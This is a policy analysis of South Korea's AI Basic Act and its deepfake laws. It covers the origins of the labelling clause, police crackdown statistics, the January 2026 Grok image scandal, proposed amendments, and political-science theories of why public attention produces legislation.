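The Act does little about sexual deepfakes even when the operator is easy to find. In January 2026 people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs into sexual ones. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, used the case to show that the Act would only require a label on such images and expose xAI to a fine of up to 30 million won. A label helps people who might think a picture is real, but someone whose classmates are sharing a sexual fake of her suffers even if they know it is fake.

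### Where the labelling clause came from

As far as published descriptions show, the draft of February 2023 required only a notice about high-risk AI and did not require generated content to be labelled. The labelling duty therefore entered the text between then and the committee's vote in November 2024. The school scandal of August 2024 falls within that period, so it could have been the cause.

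Labelling was already government policy by then. On 21 May 2024 the government adopted a plan for a "new digital order", which included a legal duty to mark AI-generated content. It presented the duty mainly as a remedy for fake news made with deepfakes. The general election had taken place six weeks earlier, under the new ban on deepfakes in campaigns. Several of the AI bills that members filed in June, two months before anyone published a list of schools, also required companies to label the output of generative AI.

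The wording of the clause suggests that it was modelled on the EU AI Act, which also requires a notice when people deal with an AI system, machine-readable marks on generated content, and disclosure of deepfakes. The EU act relaxes the deepfake rule for artistic works, where the disclosure must not "hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". The Korean exception uses nearly the same test, which two legislatures would be unlikely to choose independently.

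But Korean lawmakers changed who must disclose a deepfake. The EU puts this duty on anyone who uses an AI system professionally, such as an advertiser or film-maker, while South Korea puts it on the company that supplies the tool or service. Neither rule covers people who make fakes privately.

In public statements before August 2024, politicians who linked deepfakes to AI regulation were usually concerned about elections. The exception was Kim Sang-hee, the deputy speaker, who cited sexual deepfakes in 2021 but wanted to amend a different law. After August, lawmakers who wanted platforms to label AI content in response to the scandal proposed this in bills on the Network Act.

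Jo In-cheol of the Democratic Party sponsored both the deepfake change to the Network Act and one of the 19 AI bills. He described the first as a way to eradicate sexual deepfakes. According to Asia Business Daily's *Jo Incheol*, he presented the second as support for the AI industry, and especially for Gwangju, which has invested 426.5 billion won (about 300 million dollars) in an AI industrial complex since 2020. The bill, which he filed in June, would have secured support for such complexes.

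When the Act passed, the Ministry of Science and ICT's press release listed its three parts as new national bodies, help for industry, and a foundation of trust for high-impact and generative AI. The minister, Yoo Sang-im, said it would remove uncertainty for companies, encourage large investments and help make the country one of the world's top three in AI, as 박 reported. He did not mention deepfakes in that statement, although they had been the biggest AI story of the year and politicians usually claim credit when they think they have answered a public demand.

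The scandal may still have influenced the law. The separate paragraph on realistic fakes could have come from a bill filed in the autumn, or from the subcommittee that merged the texts in November. By then a member who opposed labels would have had to explain that position to voters who had just seen the list of schools. The scandal probably made the clause easier to accept, but officials and members had already proposed it.

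Industrial policy accounts for much more of the Act. 양승엽 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, describes the Act as a mix of the European approach, which stresses basic rights, and the American approach, which stresses industry, with more emphasis on the American. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) points out that the Act has no equivalent of the EU's "unacceptable risk" category, which covers AI uses that the EU bans.

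The critics of 2023 won two changes through written opinions and years of argument. The final Act has no article headed "permit first, regulate later", and Article 35 provides for the impact assessments that the human rights commission had wanted, though in a weak form. No AI petition of those years asking for either change had anywhere near as many supporters as the deepfake petitions.

### The Seoul summit and the computing threshold

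Article 32, on the safety of very large models, has a different origin, an international AI summit that South Korea and Britain held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, which followed one at Bletchley Park in England. Sixteen companies, including Samsung and Naver, promised to publish how they would assess severe risks from their most advanced models and to stop developing a model if they could not control the risks. Ten countries and the EU agreed to link their AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models.

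South Korea did not yet have such an institute, but Yoon promised the governments and researchers at the summit that it would set one up. It opened within a state electronics research institute on 27 November 2024, the day after the committee approved the AI bill. Parliament later gave it a legal basis in Article 12 of the act.

Article 32 applies to models whose training takes at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (calculations) in total. The ministry set this threshold in its implementing decree, as the Act itself does not specify one. Lee's 2026 article describes the figure as calculations per second, which would measure a computer's speed. The threshold is the same as the one in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and ten times the EU's threshold for its strictest rules on general-purpose models.

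Besides being large enough, a model must use the most advanced technology and potentially have a broad impact on basic rights, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters. When the Act took effect, officials acknowledged that no model in the world met the requirements. This will change as models grow, but in its first year the article was mainly symbolic.

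Experts clearly influenced this part of the law. Early in 2023 no country had a law that used a computing threshold, and few Korean voters are likely to have heard of one since. The idea came from AI researchers and policy specialists, mostly in the United States and Britain, and reached Seoul through the summit and the officials who prepared it. Nobody had much reason to oppose the threshold, because the subject was technical and no Korean company had a model large enough to meet it.

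The same network gave deepfakes little attention. The Seoul commitments concerned severe risks from the most powerful models, while the bots that made sexual fakes of pupils used small, freely available image tools that a threshold based on computing power would miss.

### Startups, rights groups and a year without fines

The Ministry of Science and ICT had a year to write the decree. It planned to publish a draft by the end of June 2025 but did not release one until 8 September. It then took comments on a revised version from 12 November to 22 December, leaving a month before the Act took effect. It also announced that it would impose no fines for at least a year.

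Startups complained the loudest. In December 2025 the Startup Alliance, which represents them, surveyed 101 AI startups, and 98 per cent said they were not ready to comply. Its co-head, Lim Jung-wook, said there was some resentment among founders, who asked "why do we have to be the first to do this?", according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026). The group feared that the vague law would lead companies to choose safe but less inventive products.

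The survey shows that companies had not prepared, which is unsurprising because the final rules were only weeks old. It does not show that the rules are too strict, since most startups would only have to display a notice and mark their output. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, because a company that screens job applicants or patients needs to know whether its system counts as high-impact. Small companies also have no lawyers to work this out, and the Act makes few allowances for them.

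*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by ITIF, an American think tank that favours light regulation, praised the Act for combining strategy, industrial policy and regulation in one statute, but called its regulatory mandates "blunt". In April 2025 Hwang Jung-a, who had sponsored one of the 19 bills, proposed delaying the Act's regulatory parts until January 2029. Parliament kept the original start date, and the period without fines was in effect the compromise.

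Rights groups criticised the Act for the opposite reason. The day after it took effect, Minbyun and three other organisations complained that it had almost no provisions to protect citizens. They argued that the "users" it protects are often the hospitals, banks and public offices that buy AI systems, while patients and borrowers assessed by those systems have hardly any rights. The human rights commission warned that the decree was too unclear and would leave gaps.

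These groups had a good case. Under the Act, people affected by an AI system should be able to get an explanation, but this is only a general principle and applies only as far as is technically reasonable. The maximum fine would trouble a startup but not a company the size of xAI. The EU, by contrast, can fine a company up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover for the worst breaches.

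President Lee Jae-myung mostly sided with industry. On the day the Act took effect, he asked officials to listen to companies' concerns, support startups and manage expected side effects in advance. Choi, Ko and colleagues write in *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* that his government regards AI as a key driver of economic growth. Officials were already considering a longer period without fines.

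The period has an exception for cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The ministry could argue that this exception covers an AI service that produces large numbers of sexual deepfakes. It could then investigate the service and order it to change, though the order would most likely concern its missing labels.

### Amendments in the first year

Parliament passed the first substantive amendment to the Act on 30 December 2025. It became law on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act itself came into force. Much of the amendment took effect on 21 July, including measures on public purchases of AI products and on people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Articles added since the Act passed cover help with the cost of AI products and the founding of research institutes. Companies were still unsure which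 systems counted as high-impact.

Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members proposed nine more amendments. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, describes eight of them:

| Sponsor | Party | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Hyun | Democratic | Companies must set limits on what AI agents can do and manage the risks of connecting them to other systems |
| Lee Hun-gi | Democratic | State in law that companies can train AI on data that is not personal |
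| Kim Woo-young | Democratic | No label when AI only helps with simple editing, such as backgrounds or colour |
| Chae Hyun-il | Democratic | Security checks before public bodies use AI |
| Ahn Cheol-soo | People Power | Developers add marks that machines can read, and service providers add labels that people can see |
| Kim Seong-won | People Power | The state designates and manages models that threaten national security or public safety |
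| Jeon Jong-deok | Progressive | Count AI that assigns or manages workers as high-impact |
| Not named | Not named | Include children and teenagers among the groups vulnerable to AI |

The ninth was probably a 20 July bill on human rights and discrimination, recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act to establish human rights protections* (2026). By 7 August, seven of the nine bills had gone to the committee for science, ICT and broadcasting.

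Two of the bills would change the labelling rules, and both would mainly help companies. Kim Woo-young's exemption makes sense for a corrected sky, but someone editing a photo can also change a person's body by "simple" steps, so the exemption would need careful wording. Ahn's division of duties would end uncertainty about who has to add which mark. No bill in the list was a response to sexual deepfakes, nearly two years after the school scandal, probably because members regarded those as a matter for criminal law and the Network Act.

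Another change, which had already passed by October, requires organisations that create AI training data with government money to share it through a public site, with exceptions for trade secrets, personal data, copyright and national security. It takes effect in April 2027, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부사업으로 만든 AI 데이터 개방 확대…국무회의 통과* (2026).

Some members thought that the Act could not serve citizens without a second law. On 2 September Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and 11 colleagues proposed one on AI in public services. *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의…공공서비스·국민 권리 강화* (김, 2026) reports that the bill would give everyone the right to have an AI decision explained and reviewed, and to ask for redress. A special subcommittee would investigate violations and could order corrections. These remedies are close to those the human rights commission asked for in 2023.

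Two months later, on 6 November, the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates AI policy across ministries, adopted a framework for all AI legislation under which new laws should be the exception. In about 29 months, members of the 22nd Assembly had proposed 477 bills that mentioned AI, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. The committee's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said the aim was rules that companies could predict and citizens could feel safe with, as reported by 조 (2026) in *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"*.

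Ministries are to amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law first, and to clarify companies' existing duties before adding new ones. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) describes exceptions for defence and national security, which need separate laws because the Act does not cover them, and for AI data centres, which may get one. The government will also legislate quickly if misuse of AI causes a real danger to people's lives, bodies or basic rights that existing laws cannot deal with. ETNews' *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…국가AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* (2026) lists this immediate response to harm as one of four basic principles.

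The last principle describes fairly well what parliament did about deepfakes in 2020 and 2024. It also partly resembles "permit first, regulate later", since the fast procedure begins only once a danger has become real. However, the framework guides ministries and does not bind members of the Assembly, who can propose a new law after the next scandal whatever the committee has decided.

### Platforms that spread unlabelled fakes

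The largest gap in the labelling rules appears after content leaves the AI service, when someone can crop out a logo, or record the screen and post the copy. Shin & Kim point out that the Act gives the authorities no basis for penalising anyone other than an AI business operator for removing a label. A video platform that only shows other people's content has no duty under the Act to check for labels, keep them visible or add missing ones.

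The Act therefore works only if the label stays on the content, and the people most likely to remove it are those who want to deceive. The guidelines require a visible label on deepfakes, which is the easiest kind to remove. An invisible mark is harder to remove and would let platforms detect AI content automatically, but the Act does not require platforms to check for one.

A bill to amend the Network Act would require those who post advertisements to label AI content in them, in line with the government's December 2025 plan. It would cover advertisements in which fake doctors and celebrities sell pills, but not fake news reports or sexual images outside advertising. Under the November framework, the obvious way to go further would be to amend the Act again and require large platforms to preserve labels. Even that would not cover the closed chat rooms where pupils share fakes of their classmates.

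## What the deepfake laws achieved, and the new bills of 2025 and 2026

On 1 November 2024, two weeks after the stricter Article 14-2 took effect, South Korean police began a year-long crackdown on online sex crimes. They started a second on 17 November 2025. The results show how police used the new law, but such figures also rise when more victims come forward or police investigate more actively.

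### Two police crackdowns

The first set of figures comes from Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025), and the second from 김 (2026), *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거*.

| | 1 Nov 2024 to 31 Oct 2025 | 17 Nov 2025 to 31 Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Online sex crimes reported | 4,413 | 4,411 |
| – sexual deepfakes | 1,553 | 1,168 |
| – sexual exploitation material showing minors | 1,513 | 1,314 |
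| – secretly filmed images | 857 | 1,115 |
| – other illegal sexual content | 490 | 814 |
| Cases solved | 3,411 | 3,267 |
| People apprehended | 3,557 | 3,430 |
| People held in custody | 221 | 148 |
| Teenagers among all suspects | 47.6% | 44% |

Deepfakes made up 35.2 per cent of the crimes reported in the first crackdown. The Korea Times gives this as their share of the crimes police detected, which is a smaller total. It also reports that 1,761 teenagers were apprehended, but teenagers were 47.6 per cent of the 3,557 suspects, or about 1,693. The police release, as Financial News reported it, gave the percentage but no headcount. The figure of 1,761 would fit a total of about 3,700 suspects, so it probably comes from a slightly different count.

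The 1,553 cases leave out deepfakes of minors that police recorded under the child protection law. With those, the total was 1,827. Police probably counted each crime once and added 274 cases for the wider total, since the four categories add up to exactly 4,413. However, The Korea Herald wrote in November 2025 that police counted deepfakes of minors in both categories.

Police solved 1,462 of the 1,827 cases, or 80 per cent. In 2023 they made arrests in only 48 per cent of cases involving faked sexual images. The two percentages cover slightly different crimes, but that can't explain such a large improvement. The new law explains some of the improvement, because suspects can no longer escape by saying they made the images for themselves. But most of the cases police suspended in 2023 had stalled because officers could not find or identify the suspect. Widening the offence does not help with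 that, so better investigation probably mattered at least as much.

In the second crackdown, police opened 879 undercover investigations, more than three times as many as the year before, and apprehended 877 people through them. They had opened 515 in the three years to September 2024, during which the law allowed undercover investigations only in cases with child victims.

Police also pursued customers. From 2023 to February 2026, a man in his twenties advertised on social media that he would make sexual videos from photographs of people his customers knew. Police caught him and 112 customers, all men. Buying a sexual deepfake of an adult became an offence only in October 2024, so a seller's customer list is now much more useful to investigators.

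Most suspects are still teenagers, but their share has fallen. In 2024 teenagers made up 251 of the 318 people accused of deepfake crimes, or 79 per cent, according to *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by South Korean teens nearly double* (Yoon, 2025). Their share was about 62 per cent in the first crackdown and 59 per cent in the second. Fewer boys may be making fakes of their classmates, or undercover officers may be finding more adults.

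School cases have continued. In July 2026 police in southern Gyeonggi Province identified eight boys at one middle school who had turned everyday photographs of ten girls there into sexual images and shared them. Police sent the four boys who were 14 or older to prosecutors. The other four were too young for criminal punishment and went to the juvenile court, according to 서울신문's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026).

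### Did deepfake crime fall in 2026?

Police counted 1,176 deepfake crimes from January to October 2026, 26 per cent fewer than the 1,603 in the same months of 2025, and credited the fall to tougher penalties and the response across government. The crackdown's total was lower, at 1,168 cases, even though it covered eleven and a half months, so the two counts must use different records or dates. But the crackdown totals also fell by about a quarter, so the decline is fairly certain.

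A fall in reported crimes may not mean that people are making fewer fakes. Victims tend to report in waves. Of the 964 reports police received from January to 25 October 2024, more than half came after police announced a crackdown in late August, according to The Korea Times' *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year* (2024). The 2025 total probably includes many late reports of older images, and there would have been fewer of these by 2026.

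The table also shows that reports of secret filming rose by 30 per cent, so victims were still going to the police, which makes a real fall in deepfakes more believable. But "other illegal sexual content", which is mainly obscene material with no identified victim, rose by two thirds. If officers put AI images in this category when they could not show that the woman was real, part of the fall is only a change in how the images were classified.

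The KCSC's figures point the other way. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) reported 23,109 sexual deepfakes in 2024, 15,808 in 2025 and 17,378 in the first eight months of 2026. It describes them as videos awaiting review, but its totals for earlier years match the KCSC's removal requests almost exactly, so these are probably removal requests too. The trend is clearer in monthly averages, with 2024 split at the school scandal.

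| Period | Sexual deepfakes | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,187 | about 600 |
| January to July 2024 | nearly 6,500 | about 930 |
| August to December 2024 | about 16,600 | about 3,300 |
| 2025 | 15,808 | about 1,300 |
| January to August 2026 | 17,378 | about 2,200 |

The rate fell in 2025 because it had been unusually high during the scandal's five-month peak, when the KCSC assigned more staff to the search and worried people sent in reports. Excluding those five months, the rate rose in every period.

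The 2026 rate may be somewhat too high. The government replaced the KCSC with a new body in the autumn of 2025, and according to the Gyeonggi foundation, the KCSC's subcommittee on digital sex crimes ran only until September. If decisions slowed during the changeover, the 2026 count would include some images from 2025.

Both trends could be real, because the KCSC mostly finds fakes of celebrities on open websites, while the police mainly learn of fakes that victims discover and report. Tougher South Korean penalties could deter schoolboys in the country without affecting websites abroad.

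The state support centre handles secretly filmed and leaked images as well as deepfakes. In 2025 it removed 318,000 videos and photographs for 10,600 people, three quarters of them women and girls, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea's women web sleuths fight AI deepfake porn* (2026). Twenty-three women do this work, an average of about 14,000 items each that year. One of them said she had seen more fakes of ordinary women and girls since 2025, and that the victims were getting younger. The centre helped far fewer people than the 28,356 "victims" police say they referred to it in the first crackdown, so that figure probably counts referrals rather than people.

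### Sentences under the new law

In the first crackdown, police apprehended 1,438 people for deepfake crimes and held 72 of them, or 5 per cent, in custody before trial, according to Moon (2025) in *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes*. Many of those not held were minors.

A case in Seoul shows how the change to Article 14-2 helps adult victims. In September 2026 the Seoul Northern District Court sentenced a 30-year-old student to 18 months in prison for using AI to put the faces of seven people, including colleagues in his university laboratory, into sexual images and videos. He made 1,141 files over six months, and the court found no evidence that he had shared any of them, Park (2026) reported in *International student gets 18 months for creating 1,100 deepfakes of colleagues*. Before October 2024 prosecutors would have had to prove that he intended to share them,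 and would probably have failed.

The sentence was half the three years prosecutors had sought and far below the maximum of ten and a half years for habitual offenders. The judge called the conduct particularly serious, but took into account that the defendant had admitted everything and had no record. He had also deposited 7 million won, about 5,200 dollars, for each victim, but they refused the money. The court ordered 40 hours of treatment and barred him for five years from jobs with children or disabled people.

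Courts have been much harsher when deepfakes were part of blackmail and rape. In November 2025 a Seoul court gave a life sentence to the leader of a Telegram group that had abused more than 200 people, most of them teenagers. The other crimes made life imprisonment possible, so the case is weak evidence of how courts punish deepfakes alone. Two sentences are also too few to show whether judges have stopped suspending prison terms, which they did in nearly half of the earlier cases that Cho examined.

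Fear of deepfakes has become a tool for blackmail. Moon describes four teenagers who told girls on social media that fake videos of them were circulating, and used this lie to make the girls produce real videos. Police found 79 recordings made over ten months.

### Telegram and other foreign services

Police arrested the Telegram group's leader in January 2025 and said the case was the first in which Telegram had given them data about a suspect. During 2025 they reported that the company was answering most of their requests. Telegram had begun cooperating in the autumn of 2024, soon after its founder was arrested in France and South Korean police opened their own inquiry into the company.

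Foreign companies as a whole cooperate less consistently. Police had sent foreign messaging services and platforms 26,697 requests for data and received answers to about 15,466, or 58 per cent, according to figures The Korea Times reported from a forum held by Amnesty International Korea in August 2026. An answer may also contain nothing useful, because a service can only hand over data it has kept.

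Removing the images is even harder. Kim Byung-joon, who leads the KCSC's team for preventing their spread, told the forum that foreign sites rarely comply with its requests and that there is "no practical way to compel them". Even when South Korean providers block a page, other servers can still deliver copies of it.

Police have had more success when they could reach the people behind a site. In the second crackdown they caught 38 operators of illegal sites and froze 3.35 billion won (about 2.4 million dollars) in advertising income and other proceeds. They destroyed the original videos or shut down the service at about 70 sites.

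### What was left undone after martial law

The Gyeonggi foundation observed in its December 2025 report that public attention had faded after the martial law crisis. Few people were protesting about deepfake crimes in the first ten months of 2025, but police recorded more of them than in any comparable period before.

The criminal laws kept working because police and prosecutors could use them routinely. Other measures depended on continued effort by the government or parliament, and three of them made little progress.

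- **Removal from foreign sites.** Other countries give their regulators stronger powers. Australia's online safety regulator can order a company, or the person who posted an image, to take it down within 24 hours, and can seek fines if they do not. A United States law of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours. Such orders work on companies with a business to lose, and would do little against an anonymous site.
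- **The Budapest Convention.** By November 2025, 81 countries had ratified the treaty on cybercrime, including the United States and Japan, but South Korea had still not joined. Members must be able to order a company to preserve data quickly, before a suspect deletes it. At the forum in August 2026 Cho Seung-no, a Seoul police team leader, also asked for liaison offices in the countries where the main platforms are based.
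- **Prevention in schools.** Lessons still consist mostly of warnings about the law.

The evidence conflicts on what pupils know about sexual deepfake crimes. Cho Seung-no said that many young suspects "did not realize it was a serious offense", but in the Education Ministry's survey of November 2024, nearly nine in ten pupils called sexual deepfakes a crime. The survey is probably more reliable, since suspects have a reason to plead ignorance, but knowing that deepfakes are a crime has not been enough to prevent them. In the same survey, 85 per cent of pupils said victims needed help with deleting the images, more than chose a quick investigation.

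To support its proposed lessons for bystanders, the Gyeonggi foundation cites a 2023 survey in which 40.8 per cent of young people had been offenders, victims or both in online violence in general, including insults. The foundation presents this as a figure for digital sex crimes, but the share affected by those crimes must be much lower.

The foundation also has a stake in the issue because it runs the support centre for Gyeonggi Province, but its complaint about staffing is specific. In 2024 the province merged the centre into a larger unit on violence against women, and the centre's staff fell from about 20 to 13. The larger unit took over prevention lessons and publicity, and the foundation thinks both became weaker.

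Kim Yeo-jin, the campaigner who blamed gender inequality at the 2024 rally, told AFP in July 2026 that "no amount of removal efforts will be enough" unless society and schools address that inequality.

### The response to Grok

The Grok scandal of January 2026 could have revived the subject. Users of X were asking xAI's chatbot to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results in public replies. Over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, it made an estimated 6,700 sexualised images an hour. At that rate, Grok would have passed the KCSC's total for the first eight months of 2026 in under three hours, although the estimate is worldwide and includes many pictures of people in swimwear.

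Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days, and the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation. South Korea responded more cautiously. On 14 January the Korea Media Communications Commission, which had replaced the KCC the previous October, asked X for a plan to protect minors from sexual content made with Grok. It also reminded the company that making, distributing or keeping sexual deepfakes without consent is a crime in South Korea. The Personal Information Protection Commission, which had fined the maker of the Iruda chatbot in 2021, began a preliminary inquiry. Also on 14 January, xAI said it would stop X users from editing real people into revealing clothes, but some users found they still could.

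The caution had a legal reason, as officials had much less to use against xAI than against its users. Article 14-2 already applied to anyone in South Korea who asked Grok for a sexual image of a real woman, or who kept one, though a court would have to decide whether a picture of her in a bikini meets the "sexual desire or shame" test. The platform laws of 2020 deal with images that users spread, and the AI Basic Act, which took effect eight days later, requires a label. No South Korean law clearly obliged xAI to stop its tool from making the images.

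Other governments were considering rules on the tools themselves. Britain said it would ban apps made for undressing people in photographs. The Gyeonggi foundation reads the EU's AI Act as already allowing a ban on systems that make sexually explicit deepfakes, even if the provider meant no harm. That is a broad reading of a clause about manipulative techniques, but South Korea has no rule of that kind.

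The student convicted in September 2026 had searched for ways around Grok's safeguards. South Korea deals with such tools by punishing the user after the offence, and his prison term is an example.

### The bill on invented people

Image generators can also make sexual pictures of people who do not exist, and Article 14-2 does not apply to those. In a case that the newspaper Dong-A Ilbo reported in 2025, prosecutors accused a man in Goyang, a city next to Seoul, of sharing sexual deepfakes of women in a Telegram chat room. His lawyer argued that AI had invented the women, and the court acquitted him because the evidence did not establish that there were any real victims.

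Huh Young and nine other members of the governing Democratic Party, together just enough to propose a bill, want to close the gap. Their amendment to the Sexual Violence Punishment Act would cover sexual material made with AI or similar technology that shows an invented person who could be mistaken for a real one. Jung (2026), in *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people*, sets out the penalties:

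- Making, distributing, selling or publicly showing it would carry up to seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, about 36,000 dollars.
- Possessing, buying, storing or watching it would carry up to three years or 30 million won.

These are the penalties that parliament set in 2024 for fakes of real people.

The sponsors' best argument is that prosecutors would no longer have to prove that the woman in a realistic picture exists. She may be unidentified and never learn about the picture, and as generators improve, any defendant can claim, perhaps falsely, that he made her up. The bill might also help with a problem that the Gyeonggi foundation has raised, that AI can now draw a recognisable woman without altering any photograph of her. But if the court convicts on the basis that the image shows an invented person, a real woman it depicts may once again not count as a victim, and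 could lose the support that comes with that status.

The sponsors also say that such images cause "sexual humiliation or disgust" and have become a serious social problem. This argument is weaker because, if the images show no real person, the harm is to public morals, which obscenity law already protects. Sharing obscene images online carries up to one year in prison, and the man in Goyang could have faced that charge. The bill would raise the maximum to seven years and extend the crime to people who make or watch the images without sharing them.

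Jung cites a rise in recorded deepfake crimes from 31 cases in 2020 to 550 in 2024. These cases fall under a law that requires a real victim, so the figures do not fully show how serious the problem is.

Parliament removed the intent-to-distribute requirement in 2024 because a woman has an interest in nobody making a sexual deepfake of her. That reason doesn't apply when the person depicted is imaginary. Under the bill, an adult who made a realistic sexual picture of an imaginary couple for his own use would face the same seven-year maximum as someone who made one of a real colleague. Someone who watched it could go to prison for up to three years, while watching ordinary pornography with real actors is legal, a difference that would be hard to defend.

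Constitutional case law gives the sponsors some support. In June 2026 the Constitutional Court upheld a minimum sentence of five years for distributing virtual sexual images of children for profit, 박 (2026) reported in *헌재 "'가상 아동 성착취물'도 징역 5년 이상, 합헌"*. The court therefore accepts severe punishment for images with no real victim. But that case concerned images of children distributed for profit, while the bill covers images of adults and includes private viewing. A narrower offence of distributing such images as if they showed a real person would deal with the Goyang problem and restrict freedom much less.

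By August 2026 the Legislation and Judiciary Committee had passed the bill to its subcommittee for detailed review.

### Plans for websites and personal details

In August 2026 the government announced that it would seek to make it a crime merely to open a website for sexual abuse material, according to 서울신문's *성 착취물 사이트 개설만 해도 처벌* (2026). Investigators would be legally allowed to break into such sites and delete the original files. The plan would also block the advertising that funds the sites and freeze their operators' accounts.

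The hacking power resembles the "online search" that Ryu Bu-gon suggested and parliament left out in 2024, but it goes further because officers would destroy files as well as read them. This would address the complaint that blocking leaves the originals online. However, the server is usually in another country, whose authorities may regard the deletion as an attack. The files are also evidence, so officers would need to preserve a copy that a court could trust. Cutting off money raises fewer objections and has already worked in some cases.

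At the Amnesty forum a week later, speakers asked the authorities to stop images before they spread and to hold foreign platforms responsible, according to 서울신문's *“디지털 성착취, 사전대응 필요”…AI시대 ‘패러다임 변화’ 목소리* (2026). Stopping the spread beforehand would mean checking uploads against known images or scanning them with AI. In closed chat rooms, this raises the same privacy problem as the government's 2024 plan for automatic detection.

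In November 2026 Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party proposed a more modest change to the Telecommunications Business Act. Online services would have to delete or block a victim's personal details quickly, according to HuffPost Korea's *정보통신 기업에 '디지털 성범죄 피해자 신상정보 신속 차단' 의무 부여* (2026). Support centres have been able to request this since 2024, but companies do not have to comply. Posting a name, school or telephone number alongside a fake image can do great harm because it lets strangers find the woman. Victims report that people contact them to demand meetings or threaten to spread the images further. The duty would be easiest to enforce against domestic companies such as Naver and Kakao.

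## Explanations of when public attention produced law

About 390,000 people signed the petition of January 2021 against sexual deepfakes of singers, and parliament passed no law in response. In 2024 it rewrote Article 14-2 within 32 days of a list of schools spreading online. In December 2023, without any public campaign, it banned election deepfakes in less than four weeks. Four explanations might account for these differences:

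- The harm had visible victims with whom the public could identify.
- A drafted bill was waiting.
- The remedy was cheap and had no organised opponent, which is more often true of prison terms than of duties on platforms.
- Foreign laws and expert networks supplied the agenda, whatever the public thought.

### What the theories predict

The explanation based on visible victims rests mainly on Birkland's work on focusing events. *After Disaster* (1997) adds the condition that officials and the public learn of the harm at almost the same time, so officials can't play the problem down before people ask what will be done about it. The theory predicts quick action after a sudden shock and little after a gradual increase, such as the yearly doubling of the KCSC's removal requests up to 2023. Birkland also found that disasters changed policy more when specialists were already organised to use them,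 as with earthquakes, than when they were not, as with hurricanes.

Kingdon's theory supports the explanation that public attention produces law when bills are already waiting. He described problems, proposals and politics as three streams that are usually separate. Specialists work on proposals for years whether or not anyone wants them, and "policy entrepreneurs" attach one to a problem when the politics allow it. If so, a law passed quickly after an event should have been drafted before it.

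Anthony Downs, an American economist, described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in 1972. At first only specialists worry about a problem. Then an event alarms the public, who believe the government can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage people realise what a solution would cost, in the fourth they lose interest, and in the fifth the problem gets only occasional attention. The theory implies that most laws will pass in the second stage, and that measures with hidden or distant costs are the most likely to pass.

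In *Penal Populism* (2007), the criminologist John Pratt explained the appeal of prison terms by arguing that politicians follow what they take to be the public's wish for punishment and pay less attention to judges and criminologists. If he is right, sentences should get longer after a notorious crime, whether or not specialists think longer sentences will work.

The explanation from expert networks also draws on Kingdon. He distinguished participants in public view, such as presidents, parties and the press, who mostly decide which subjects get attention, from officials and academics, who work out of sight and mostly supply the policy options. If officials and academics also choose the subject, a law should come soon after conferences and foreign statutes on that subject, and its wording should resemble the language used in them.

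### Korean laws that followed a single case

Korean scholars have applied these theories to laws that passed in a similar way to the deepfake laws. *Analysis of Changes in Digital Sex Crimes and Evaluation of Policy Implementation* (Kim, Kim and Hong, 2024) examined how effective the Nth Room laws had been rather than why parliament passed them.

The most detailed study, Kang and Nam's *A Study on the Change in the Flow of Traffic Safety Policy* (2023), concerns the 2019 law on traffic accidents involving children. A car killed a seven-year-old boy on a crossing near a school on 11 September 2019, and the National Assembly passed the law on 10 December, 90 days later. Kang and Nam combined Kingdon's theory with Downs's. They counted newspaper articles by week and fitted a curve to the counts in separate pieces, joined at chosen turning points. Coverage peaked in the last week of November,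 when the Legislation and Judiciary Committee approved the law.

The boy's parents had posted a Blue House petition on 1 October, but it closed with 112,789 signatures, short of the 200,000 needed for a reply. On 19 November they questioned President Moon on live television, and he promised action. A second petition gathered about 415,000 signatures. The television appearance therefore probably mattered at least as much as the petitions.

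Kang and Nam also searched the Assembly's records for earlier bills. Over four Assemblies, members had proposed 171 changes to the Road Traffic Act concerning children's safety, and 92 of them had lapsed. This supports Kingdon's view that proposals exist before the event that gets them passed. But the most disputed part of the law, a sentence of three years to life for killing a child in a school zone, belonged to a different Act. Members proposed no such change to that Act in the first three Assemblies and only three in the fourth, so the punishment was largely a response to the event.

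Two researchers found no record of an Assembly hearing, seminar or debate on the change. Police had found that the driver was within the 30-kilometre-an-hour speed limit. By March 2020, when the law took effect, many drivers thought it unfair, and coverage rose again. This matches Downs's third stage, in which people notice the drawbacks of a remedy after adopting it.

Kang and Nam's curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose its turning points from the same graph it was meant to fit and it explains about 56 per cent of the variation in coverage. It describes the rise and fall of attention well enough, but cannot show that attention caused the vote.

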